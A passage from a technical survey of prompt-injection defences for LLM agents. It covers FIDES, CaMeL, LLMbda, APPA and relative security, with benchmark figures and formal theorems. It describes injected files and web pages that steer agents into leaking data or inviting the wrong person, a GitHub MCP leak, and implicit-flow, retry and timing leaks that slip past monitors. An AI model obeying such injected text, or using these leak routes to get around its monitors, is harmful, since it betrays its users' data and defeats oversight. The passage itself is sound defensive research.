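3. For a value that the agent should copy exactly, code searches the permitted tool's original output. If the value is missing, a language model decides whether to accept it.

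According to the paper, the third check catches EVIL-123 because the code is not in the flight results. But the published prompt for the fallback model tells it to reject a value only if it can quote an injected instruction from the permitted tool's output, and not to treat an untraceable value as evidence. The flight results contain no such instruction, so a model that followed this prompt exactly would accept EVIL-123. The check evidently stops many attacks in practice, since removing it raised attack success on AgentDojo from 1% to 18%. Removing the first check raised it to 12%, and removing the second to 21%.

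### How long the plan stays clean

Wang and colleagues argue that injected content cannot influence the authorisation graph because none of it enters the planner's context. As with an answer regenerated from permitted documents, the guarantee comes from the absence of a path. Here it depends on the request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy.

Some requests, such as "check my inbox and reply to urgent emails", can't be fully planned in advance. For these, the planner marks where it will need to plan again and lists the tools that the later steps may use. When the agent reaches that point, the planner reads the emails and writes the remaining steps. Code enforces the tool list, which the emails can't have influenced because it was written before the planner read them. But the planner chooses the permitted sources for the later steps' parameters after reading text that an attacker may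 have written, so the guarantee no longer covers that part of the plan.

On AgentDojo, AuthGraph cut attack success from 40% to 1% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 1% with GPT-4o-mini. With Qwen-2.5-70B and DeepSeek-r1-70B, attack success fell to 2% and 3%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39% to 2% with GPT-4o. Task completion without an attack fell from 53% to 51% with GPT-4o and from 50% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini.

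The table compares AuthGraph's AgentDojo results with GPT-4o with those of the other two defences. The unprotected agents differ, so small gaps between columns mean little.

| | SEAgent | AgentArmor | AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39% → 0% | 41% → 3% | 40% → 1% |
| Legitimate AgentDojo tasks completed | No figure | 73% → 72% | 79% → 76% |
| Time per task | 1.8 → 5.8 s (API-Bank, one tool, with memory) | 20.9 s in total | 5.3 → 9.9 s |
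| Tokens | About a third more (API-Bank, with memory) | 13,609 for building the graph | 11,200 → 47,400 |
| Attacks tailored to the defence | None | None | None |

These scores alone do not justify using a graph. SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to prefer legitimate instructions, uses no graph, yet in AuthGraph's comparison on AgentDojo it completed 76% of tasks and only 2% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, 2% of attacks succeeded against AuthGraph and 9% against SecAlign, though SecAlign completed slightly more tasks. A graph would have a clearer advantage if it kept working against adaptive attackers. That is most plausible for recorded edges and plans written in a clean context, and least plausible for AgentArmor's inferred edges.

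### When the user tells the agent to trust a file

Suppose a user says, "Invite Alice to my repo. Her info is in /user/info." The plan has to allow the email address to come from that file. If an attacker has added an instruction to the file to invite a different address, the attacked run calls the same tools in the same order as a normal run, and every parameter comes from the same kind of source.

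Wang and colleagues state the problem formally. Let π(*t*) be the part of a run *t* that AuthGraph compares, namely the tool names and the type of source for each parameter. For a legitimate run *t*ₗ and an attacked run *t*ₐ of this kind,

π(*t*ₗ) = π(*t*ₐ)

so any detector that sees only π must give both runs the same verdict. They argue that the user chose to trust the file, and they exclude such cases from their results. About 40% of AgentDyn tasks delegate trust to outside content in this way, but only two of 60 samples turned into missed attacks. The exclusion is debatable, because the user asked the agent to look up Alice's address and not to obey whatever else the file contained. Under the definition in this report, the attack is instruction injection.

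AgentArmor has a setting for a similar case, in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. Allowing this caused most of its missed attacks, while forbidding it blocked many legitimate runs. SEAgent's rule would deny both invitations if the file reader counted as external and untrusted and the invitation as at least moderately sensitive. The runs do differ in the address, which π leaves out. A rule about values, such as allowing invitations only to the user's contacts, could separate the runs without a model judging why the agent chose the address.

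## Labels that travel with the data

SEAgent searches its graph before every tool call. A system can skip the search if each piece of data has a label that summarizes where it came from, and if ordinary code updates the labels whenever data is combined. Before a call to the email tool runs, the code compares the call's label with the label the tool requires. If they don't match, the code refuses the call, so the last edge of the forbidden path never forms.

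With two labels, trusted and untrusted, this gives the same answer as searching backwards through the recorded steps for an untrusted source, but improves on that search by keeping the label each message had when the agent sent it. A trusted message stays trusted even if the agent later reads a web page, whereas in SEAgent's graph it would look suspicious.

### Joining labels in the shop

Suppose a customer asks the shop assistant to email the delivery date for a kettle. The code tracks only integrity for now, and it treats the customer's request as trusted because the customer sets the assistant's task. It combines labels with Denning's ⊕, so a context has the integrity of its least trusted text.

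| Step | What happens | Integrity of the agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt P enters A's context | Trusted |
| 2 | The customer's request U joins it | Trusted ⊕ trusted = trusted |
| 3 | A asks for the supplier's page W | Trusted, so the call goes ahead |
| 4 | The text of W joins A's context | Trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted |
| 5 | A writes the instruction I | Untrusted, and I inherits the label |
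| 6 | The mail agent B reads I | Untrusted |
| 7 | B calls T, which requires a trusted call | Untrusted, so the code refuses |

The refusal stops any attack contained in the page, however it is worded, but it also stops the legitimate email with the delivery date. Because of label creep, the customer's next request for an email fails too, even if it has nothing to do with the supplier. After a long conversation, the agent can still read everything, but almost all of its other actions are blocked.

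*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* measured how much this plain design reduces task completion on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them, averaged over the benchmark's four suites. In the Slack suite, completion fell from 93% to 20%. Regenerating answers from permitted documents can reduce this loss. FIDES, CaMeL, LLMbda and APPA instead try to keep untrusted text out of the context used to make decisions.

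### FIDES stores the page where the planner can't read it

FIDES, Microsoft's planner, keeps a conversation history with a label ℓₕ and a separate memory for variables. When a tool returns a value *v* with label ℓᵥ, the plain design adds *v* to the history and sets

ℓₕ ← ℓₕ ⊕ ℓᵥ

FIDES does this instead:

- If ℓᵥ ≤ ℓₕ, it adds *v* to the history, whose label stays the same because ℓₕ ⊕ ℓᵥ = ℓₕ.
- Otherwise, it stores *v* and its label in a new variable *x* and adds only the name *x* to the history. The history's label again stays the same.

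FIDES can apply this rule to each field of a result separately, so the model may see an email's trusted date while the body stays hidden in a variable.

The model can use a variable's name as an argument in a tool call, and the planner substitutes the value once the model has settled on the call. A call therefore has a label ℓ_f for the choice of tool, which comes from the history, and a separate label ℓᵢ for each argument. Before the tool runs, code checks these labels against a policy, such as one of these:

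1. A consequential action may run only if ℓ_f ⊕ ℓ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ ℓₙ is trusted.
2. An argument may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is among the argument's permitted readers. (Text derived from two documents keeps only the readers permitted for both. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di the other, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of the two.)

Policy 1 would still block the delivery-date email because the date comes from an untrusted page. A finer policy can require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted value in the body.

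A still has to get the date out of a page it can't read. FIDES uses an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The planner can send questions about a variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. In the shop, FIDES stores the page as *x*₁, A asks the quarantined model when the kettle ships, and the answer becomes *x*₂. A then writes the instruction "send the delivery-date template to this customer, date *x*₂". Nothing from the page has entered A's context, so the call and the recipient are trusted, and the email goes out. Hidden text on the page could make the quarantined model return a false date, but it can't change the address.

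Sometimes the next step depends on what the page contains, for example if the customer wants an email only when the kettle ships this week. A then has to see an answer. It can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, or to a fixed list, which the decoding software enforces, and then inspect the variable. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label and orders types by how much information they can carry (yes or no ≤ fixed list ≤ free text), so a policy can allow an untrusted "yes" where it would block an untrusted sentence. Allowing the "yes" is endorsement, which is justified because such an answer holds few bits.

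In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. (The benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and rejected all three.) When FIDES hid variables but ran no policy checks, 21 injections succeeded, because the model could still expand a hidden variable into its own context and carry on.

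The zero is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show whether a developer who hasn't seen the attacks would label the same fields.

For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. If the agent's sequence of steps is held fixed, changing the secrets doesn't change anything public that those steps write. The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of steps, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something about the secrets that influenced that choice. The researchers accept this because they think full noninterference would essentially forbid the agent from calling any tool with public effects once it had read a secret.

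### CaMeL turns the instruction into a program

A FIDES planner decides on each step as it goes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, which writes the whole plan before any untrusted data arrives. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after seeing "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years.

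In the shop, a privileged model would read only the customer's request and the list of tools, and write something like this in a restricted version of Python:

```
page = fetch_supplier_page("kettle")
date = ask_quarantined("When does it ship?", page)
send_email(customer.address, "delivery_date", date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. On the second line, a quarantined model without tools reads the page and returns a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains that the interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their capabilities to a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". It can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

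The parsed instruction I is now a program, and there is no longer a mail agent B because the interpreter calls the email tool itself. The supplier's page can reach one argument of `send_email`, but no edge leads from the page to the text of the program, so hidden instructions on the page can't add or remove lines or replace the recipient. An application that needs several agents would need an extension such as the one in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which was tested with five models.

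This fixed structure blocks many attacks by itself. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) paired the 16 user tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite with its nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For example, an attack that tries to send money fails if the program only summarises recent transactions.

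But a program can give data any amount of control over its actions. One banking task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies off, the privileged model solved this task by writing a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. Untrusted text couldn't rewrite that program, but the program did whatever the text specified. Only the policy checks at the tools can stop malicious instructions in the file from being carried out.

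### Two leaks around the interpreter

CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and Garby and colleagues found flows that its labels miss. One is a version of the program by Fenton that Denning described:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, line 3 sets `tmp` to false and the interpreter marks `tmp` secret. Line 4 then skips its assignment, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The recipient learns whether the balance is high, although the interpreter would have blocked a plain `if balance > limit: send_email(…)`.

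The other leak is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that has the privileged model try again when a program fails. Nothing tracks labels in that loop. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so repeated retries can leak the secret one bit at a time. The privileged model also receives error messages from the failed run. CaMeL censors these messages, but they still create the edge from untrusted data to the next program that the design was supposed to remove.

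### A theorem for every agent in one language

Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, the small formal language for agent programs mentioned earlier. Its programs can prompt a model, run code that the model writes, and fork or clear a conversation. Every value has a label. The conversation has one too, which combines the labels of all the messages sent in it. To prevent leaks like Fenton's, the interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. Because the retry loop must also be written in the language, the labels cover it.

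Their theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. In the deterministic programs considered earlier, two finished runs that differed only in their secrets had to end with the same public values. A language model samples its replies, so the same input can give different results, and the theorem has to compare probabilities instead. Some runs never produce a result, because they loop forever or the interpreter stops them, so the probabilities of the results may add up to less than 1.

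Let *m* be the most restrictive label an observer can see. Write *i*₀ ∼ₘ *i*₁ if two inputs differ only in parts the observer can't see, and let μ₀(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees result *q* from each. The theorem is

*i*₀ ∼ₘ *i*₁ ⇒ μ₀ ⌣ μ₁

where μ₀ ⌣ μ₁ ("compatible") means that some ω satisfies ω(*q*) ≥ μ₀(*q*) and ω(*q*) ≥ μ₁(*q*) for every *q*, with Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1. In words, hidden inputs may change how often the program finishes, but the two sets of results could become identical if more of the unfinished runs finished.

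A small example shows why simpler definitions fail:

| Result | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | |

The program would answer "no" half the time in both cases, but when the secret is 1 those runs get stuck. Requiring equal probabilities would reject the program merely for getting stuck. Comparing only the finished runs, which Garby and colleagues tried first, doesn't work either, because "yes" then has probability 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other. Under the theorem's definition the two columns are compatible, because the larger probabilities for each answer add up to 1. If the program always answered "yes" when the secret was 1, they would add up to 1.5, and the program would violate the property.

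The definition also limits what one run can leak. Half the sum of the differences |μ₀(*q*) − μ₁(*q*)| is at most the average probability of getting no result. In the example, both quantities are 0.25. An agent that nearly always finishes therefore reveals very little per run by getting stuck. Someone who can make it fail and restart it from outside could still learn more over several runs, since the theorem covers only one.

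The proof resembles the one for slicing. Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that replaces any computation with a dummy value once its label becomes invisible to the observer. This method gives the same probabilities for *i*₀ and *i*₁ because it never uses the parts that differ. It also finishes with each visible result at least as often as the real program does, so its probabilities serve as ω.

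The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by the model. It has also checked that the interpreter that runs the agents agrees with the mathematical definition. The proof treats the model as a fixed probability distribution over replies to each conversation. It does not cover the network request to the real model or the correctness of the labels that developers give to data sources. Garby and colleagues also assume that all data sources are inside the program, and their banking tools are simulations written in LLMbda.

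Strict labels would still make many tasks impossible, so the language has an explicit `endorse` command that raises the integrity of a value. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken confidentiality. Secrets still don't affect public results beyond the limits above, however a program endorses untrusted data and whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. Endorsement does weaken integrity protection. Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, tests its program on artificial data until it works and decides what to endorse before it sees any real data. In 1,296 banking runs under attack, the attacker succeeded twice. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

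### APPA offers a way back after a refusal

A refusal normally leaves the agent stuck. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, concentrate on what it can do next. An APPA label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is a trust level. Labels combine by

(*R*, *t*) ⊕ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

With *n* possible readers and *k* trust levels, a label can narrow at most *n* + *k* − 1 times, and it never widens. If a call fails because the context has too few readers or too little trust, further reading can't repair it. So when APPA refuses a call, it searches a finite graph of permitted remedies and lists those that would work. There are four main kinds:

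- An authority, which may be a person, a rule or another model, approves this exact call once. The context keeps its label, so the next such call needs a new approval.
- A registered function produces a cleaned version of the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent completes a missing prerequisite, such as recording a legal clearance before it sends contract terms to a client.
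- A disposable copy of the conversation, called a child branch, reads the risky material in place of the main one.

The child branch is APPA's main defense against label creep. In the shop, A would fix the form of the answer, such as a date, before starting a child to read the supplier's page. Only the child's context becomes untrusted. APPA checks the form of the returned value and discards the child's conversation. The child starts with A's label because otherwise A could use it to remove the label from secrets. A well-formed answer may still be false, so it stays untrusted unless the shop has explicitly decided to trust answers of that form. Discarding the conversation doesn't undo anything the child's tools did.

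Before running a call, APPA also calculates the label the call would produce. Suppose one tool both reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. A check on the current label would pass, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's declared label before checking, so it blocks the call.

All of this needs labels on tools, and many existing tools have none. APPA allows partial labels, which combine the known part of a label with a list of sources whose labels are unknown. Data from an unlabelled tool can pass through intermediate steps, but when a check needs the missing part, a registered function must supply it, up to a ceiling set in advance. If there is no such function, APPA refuses the call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this is as safe as labelling every tool from the start, provided the functions never return a label that is too permissive,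 so the guarantee still depends on correct labels.

### Tasks completed with and without the checks

The table shows the share of tasks completed. The FIDES, CaMeL and LLMbda figures come from runs without attacks, and the FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four suites. The APPA runs included the benchmarks' planted attacks, but the system prompt didn't encourage the agent to follow them. In those runs, a task counts as completed even if an attack also succeeded.

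| Defence | Benchmark | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | o1 | 84% | 61% |
| CaMeL's policies | AgentDojo, banking | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL's policies | AgentDojo, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| LLMbda (Randori) | AgentDojo, banking | GPT-5.2 | No figure | 75% |
| LLMbda (Randori) | AgentDojo, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | No figure | 65% |
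| APPA | AgentThreatBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 69% |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 64% |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92% | 76% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp | GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 87% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 90% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 89% |

The CaMeL rows compare CaMeL with and without its policy checks, so the "without" figures already include the two-model design. Both sets of figures come from reruns by Garby and colleagues, who have a competing system. With 16 banking tasks run three times each, the margins of error are 19 to 27 percentage points, so Randori's advantage over CaMeL's policies is less certain than a doubling suggests. Part of that advantage comes from endorsement, without which Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%.

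FIDES refuses some tasks by design, since many banking tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on it. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled the variables, which o1 handled better. In the travel suite, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. The plain design with label checks completed more tasks with both models.

APPA appears to lower task completion only slightly on Bench-Corp, but Kravchenko and colleagues designed that benchmark around situations that APPA's remedies address. The benchmark does show that the remedies matter: completion with GPT-5.6 Luna across both prompt settings fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35% without the list of remedies. On AgentThreatBench, an existing suite, APPA lowered completion by 14 to 23 points. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs across the two benchmarks, though these runs reuse 44 task designs.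 Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of its injections in 160 undefended runs in the workspace suite. For a recent model, a zero on AgentDojo may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works.

### Which designs keep a system prompt secret

All four designs address injection. Whether they also protect the discount code in the shop's system prompt depends on whether the prompt gets a confidentiality label and whether anything checks the reply the customer reads.

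| Design | Protection of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| FIDES | None as described, since it assumes that system messages are public |
| CaMeL | Not from its labels on retrieved data alone |
| LLMbda | Covered by the theorem if the program labels the prompt secret and checks the reply |
| APPA | Possible if the operator restricts the prompt's readers, because APPA checks replies as well as tool calls |

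A shop could give FIDES a confidential system prompt, but hiding it from the model wouldn't help, because the model has to read it. FIDES also doesn't check replies to the user by default. The researchers' email policy allows a call if either the recipients may read the message or the choice of call is trusted. If a customer asks for the discount code by email, the call passes because the context contains nothing untrusted. That exception is sensible when the assistant's user owns the data, but here the user is the customer, from whom the shop has to keep the secret.

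CaMeL has a similar difficulty. Its interpreter tracks values that come from tools, but the privileged model writes the program after reading its own prompt. If the model copies the discount code into the program as a constant, the interpreter would have to treat the model's constants as secret to protect it, which would restrict nearly every program.

If the shop labels P operator-only in LLMbda or APPA, label creep returns, and the check would block even a sentence about the refund period. An APPA child branch wouldn't remove the restriction, because it starts with its parent's label. The shop could have an authority approve individual replies, or register a function that removes the code from them, but the secret's safety would then depend on that authority or function.

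In LLMbda, the shop could keep the discount code in one conversation and answer customers from another that has never contained it. If the program also checks that each reply is public, the theorem implies that changing the discount code doesn't affect what the customer sees, except possibly how often the assistant fails to answer.

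## Comparing an agent with one that never obeys untrusted text

Every useful agent violates noninterference. The shop assistant, for example, has to email a date from a supplier's page and tell customers the refund period from its system prompt. Declassification and endorsement permit such flows, but someone has to specify what the agent may release for each task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary copy that does the same job but never obeys untrusted text. Anything the copy reveals is part of the job, so the agent fails only if an injection makes it reveal more than the copy does.

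The comparison comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may guess which instructions it will need next and run them early, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploit this to extract secrets. Dongol, Griffin and Popescu (2024), in *Relative security*, compared such a processor with one that runs every instruction in order. In Dongol's framework for agents, PlanTERS ("Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security"), obeying an injection corresponds to running instructions early.

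### A fixed plan and a worst-case model

In PlanTERS, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of commands before the agent reads anything untrusted. A trusted interpreter runs the list. A runtime monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content, and it can change what it allows during the run.

PlanTERS makes almost no assumptions about how language models behave. The attacker chooses the model's behaviour through two functions:

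- The *parser* decides which content the model treats as an instruction. For each piece of untrusted content, it returns either nothing or a tool call, whose arguments may use anything in the agent's memory, including secrets.
- The *oracle* decides when the model obeys, and which item in its context. It depends only on how many steps the agent has taken, so the attacker has to fix the schedule in advance.

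When the model obeys an item, the agent makes the injected call and then continues with the plan. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its parser always returns nothing.

In the simplest example, Leaky Summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The plan has three commands: read her account number, read the email, and write the summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the web address. After the second command, the oracle picks the email, the parser turns it into a call to the Fetch tool, and the attacker's server receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the injection alone causes this leak.

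Fenced Summariser adds one rule to the monitor that revokes Fetch as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing.

### Relative security

Take two runs of one agent in which the attacker supplies the same content but the user's secrets differ, with σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in the other. If the attacker sees different things in the two runs, the agent leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂). An LLM agent is relatively secure if, for all σ₁ and σ₂,

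LLM agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the attacker's content may differ. In the Meeting Reply example, Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email contains only the instruction "send your calendar", with no meeting request, and the model obeys. The agent is still relatively secure, because the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in response to a genuine request.

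In Reset Code, the agent's memory also holds a private reset code, and the injection makes the agent send it too. No email could make the reference agent send that code, so relative security fails.

In the shop example, this criterion distinguishes the refund period from the discount code, which a plain path search could not do. A customer can learn the refund period by asking honest questions, so a reply that reveals it is not a new leak. An honest assistant would never reveal the discount code to an ordinary customer, so a reply that does so counts as a leak.

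Dongol uses a guessing game to illustrate a weakness in this definition. In a shop version, the assistant tells any customer whether a code they type in is valid. A customer can tell any two possible codes apart by typing in one of them, so the reference agent leaks the difference between every pair. An injection that makes the assistant print the whole code would therefore count as relatively secure, even though the reference agent's reply reveals only whether one guess was right.

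Uniform relative security rules this out by requiring a function α, fixed in advance, that converts the attacker's content for the LLM agent into content for the reference agent without using the secrets. In the shop, α must therefore use the same guess whatever the code is. The reference agent gives the same reply for any two codes that differ from that guess, while the injected agent prints the actual code in each case, so uniform relative security does not hold.

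### Where the fence has to go

The plan can also withdraw a tool itself by calling a lock, which disables the Send tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock:

| Agent | Order of events | What an injected Send call can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret, if the model obeys just before the lock |
| Middle Fence | Email, lock, secret | Anything in memory from the start, such as data from an earlier session |
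| Early Fence | Lock before the email | Nothing |

On a processor, it is enough to place a barrier just before the code that leaks. In an agent, the injected text itself includes the instruction to make the leaking call, and the model may make that call at any point after reading the text, so the barrier has to be in place before the agent first reads untrusted text.

The fence theorem generalises this to a monitor that revokes a fixed set of tools at the first untrusted read. The agent is relatively secure for every plan, every oracle and every parser that meets the second of these conditions:

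1. Each injection is a single tool call.
2. Injected instructions call only tools in the revoked set.
3. No trusted input ever grants a revoked tool back.
4. The run is finite.
5. The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's visible calls, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

In practice, the operator has to meet the second condition, although it looks like a restriction on the attacker. An attacker can use an email to request any tool, so the fence has to cover every tool the model could call.

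The proof matches each run of the LLM agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model's context contains no untrusted text it could obey, so both agents take the same steps. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call without changing its state, while the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the next step of the plan, and the monitor gives both the same answer. The attacker therefore sees the same thing in both runs, so any leak in the LLM agent also occurs in the reference agent.

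An assistant that handles one request after another needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the context, the model can obey that email, as in the Stale Loop example. The monitor can safely return the tools at the start of a fresh session, after the agent has cleared the context. For runs that may never end, the theorem also requires a fair oracle, which means that the model can't block the plan forever by obeying untrusted text.

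The theorem also depends on three assumptions about the software around the model: the model can reach tools and untrusted content only through the monitor, the attacker cannot write to any trusted source, and a denied call has no visible effect. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders would break the second assumption.

Dongol also models the attack on GitHub's MCP server, in which a public issue led an agent to publish private data in a pull request. A fence on the pull-request tool blocks the attack. But the user in the reported case had asked the agent to look at open issues, and the fence would also deny any pull request needed to deal with one. In the shop, a fence on the email tool would likewise stop the delivery-date email. Dongol points out that the fence is in effect FIDES's rule for trusted actions with a single label for the whole context, so the theorem supports the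 plain label check that halved task completion on AgentDojo.

### A leak through timing

User approval is a less drastic control because the agent can still send something after reading untrusted text. In Tool Approval, the agent reads an email, and then Alice approves a reply. Her approval permits the next Send call, whatever it contains. An injected call can use up the approval to send private data *s*, and the monitor then denies the reply Alice approved.

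In Call Approval, she approves the exact text of the reply, so an injected attempt to send *s* can succeed only if *s* is identical to that text.

| | Injected call | Planned call | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* differs from the reply | Denied | Allowed | The reply, at the usual step |
| *s* equals the reply | Allowed | Denied | The reply, one step earlier |

Call Approval is secure against an attacker who sees only content, because the message is the same in both cases. But it leaks information to an attacker who can also time the steps, who learns whether *s* equals the reply. The reference agent never reveals this.

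The content-only comparison can also miss a secret that the attacker could infer from the number of messages, because it compares two runs only if equally many visible calls occur between reads. Suppose an injection fetches a permitted page if the secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, and the plan then sends a fixed completion message. The attacker receives two messages in one case and one in the other, so the definition never compares those runs. The fence theorem avoids this problem because its proof matches each run with a reference run that looks exactly the same to the attacker.

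### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol formalised the theory and all the examples in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked every one. These checks make errors in the reasoning unlikely, but they can't show that a real agent matches the definitions.

Dongol analysed 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the other six are secure or not depending on what the attacker sees or what an injection can do. Most of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example. For instance, Allow-List permits Fetch calls only to a newsletter's address and is secure against the two injected emails that Dongol modelled. But an injection could try to fetch the newsletter's address if the secret has one value and a different address otherwise. This would leak the secret to an attacker who can see when calls happen.

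Leaky Summariser is secure with only the inbox or only Fetch but leaks with both, so checking tools one at a time isn't enough. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection sends the same secret through Fetch. The injection reveals nothing new, so the agent counts as secure. If the operator revokes Send but leaves Fetch, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, and the injected call becomes a new leak.

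A monitor that refuses everything also passes this comparison, because neither agent then reveals anything. The monitor blocks useful calls from both the reference agent and the LLM agent, so the comparison can't detect the loss. Operators have to measure task completion separately.

### Attacks outside the comparison

PlanTERS covers only leaks, so relative security still holds if the supplier's page gets the shop assistant to send a stranger an email with no secret in it, even though that is instruction injection. Dongol also excludes multi-agent systems, side channels, and probabilistic or quantitative guarantees. Agents whose model chooses every call are out of scope because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent. Tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker, are also out of scope, as are models that use a secret or the monitor's response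 to decide when to obey.

A follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), extends the comparison to relative integrity and relative robustness. Fenced agents have both properties if the fence covers every tool the parser can produce and no trusted input restores access to any of them.

The discount code is hard to protect mainly because leaking it needs no extra call. The customer is the attacker here, so the customer's message counts as untrusted, and the secret can leave in a reply that the plan was going to send anyway. Dongol's closest example is Untagged Dual LLM, in which a quarantined model reads private notes and the attacker's email, and the plan sends the model's answer to the attacker. An injection makes the model quote the notes, so the agent leaks them. Labelling the notes private stops the leak only by blocking the honest reply too. In the shop's case, a fence on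 replies would stop the assistant from answering anyone.

### Permitted leakage in AgentSecBench

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, make a similar comparison between two inputs to a single agent. One input, *O*, contains an attack, and the other, *O*₀, is a harmless counterpart. A function *L* specifies what the agent may use from each. The agent has noninterference with permitted leakage if, for every efficient attacker,

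|Pr[violation | *O*] − Pr[violation | *O*₀]| ≤ ε whenever *L*(*O*) = *L*(*O*₀)

To use this definition, someone has to write *L* and specify what counts as a violation, whereas PlanTERS uses the plan for both. But the definition allows for chance and covers forbidden actions as well as leaks.

Alpay and Alpay also record whether a defence achieves *channel closure*, meaning that it removes the forbidden secret or tool name from the context before the model runs. Marking text as untrusted never closes the channel, because the text stays in the context. For an action that the agent would execute, they derive the bound

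risk ≤ *r*(*q* + (1 − *q*)δ)

Here *q* is the probability that the channel stays open, δ is an upper limit on the chance that the model produces the forbidden item without having seen it, and *r* is the share of forbidden proposals that a final check misses. With *q* = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and *r* = 0.05, the risk is at most about 0.5%. If the attacker finds an encoding that the filter never removes, *q* rises to 1 and the bound rises to about 5%. If the final check also always misses that encoding, *r* rises to 1 and the bound no longer limits the risk.

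The experiment used two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight tasks per model in each of three games. In one game the context held another client's secret, and in another it named a forbidden tool. The table shows how many of the 16 attacks succeeded. An asterisk marks where the defence closed the channel every time.

| Defence | Secret revealed | Forbidden action proposed |
|---|---|---|
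| None | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 2 | 0* |
| Removal of other clients' records | 0* | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 3 | 0* |
| All of these combined | 0* | 0* |

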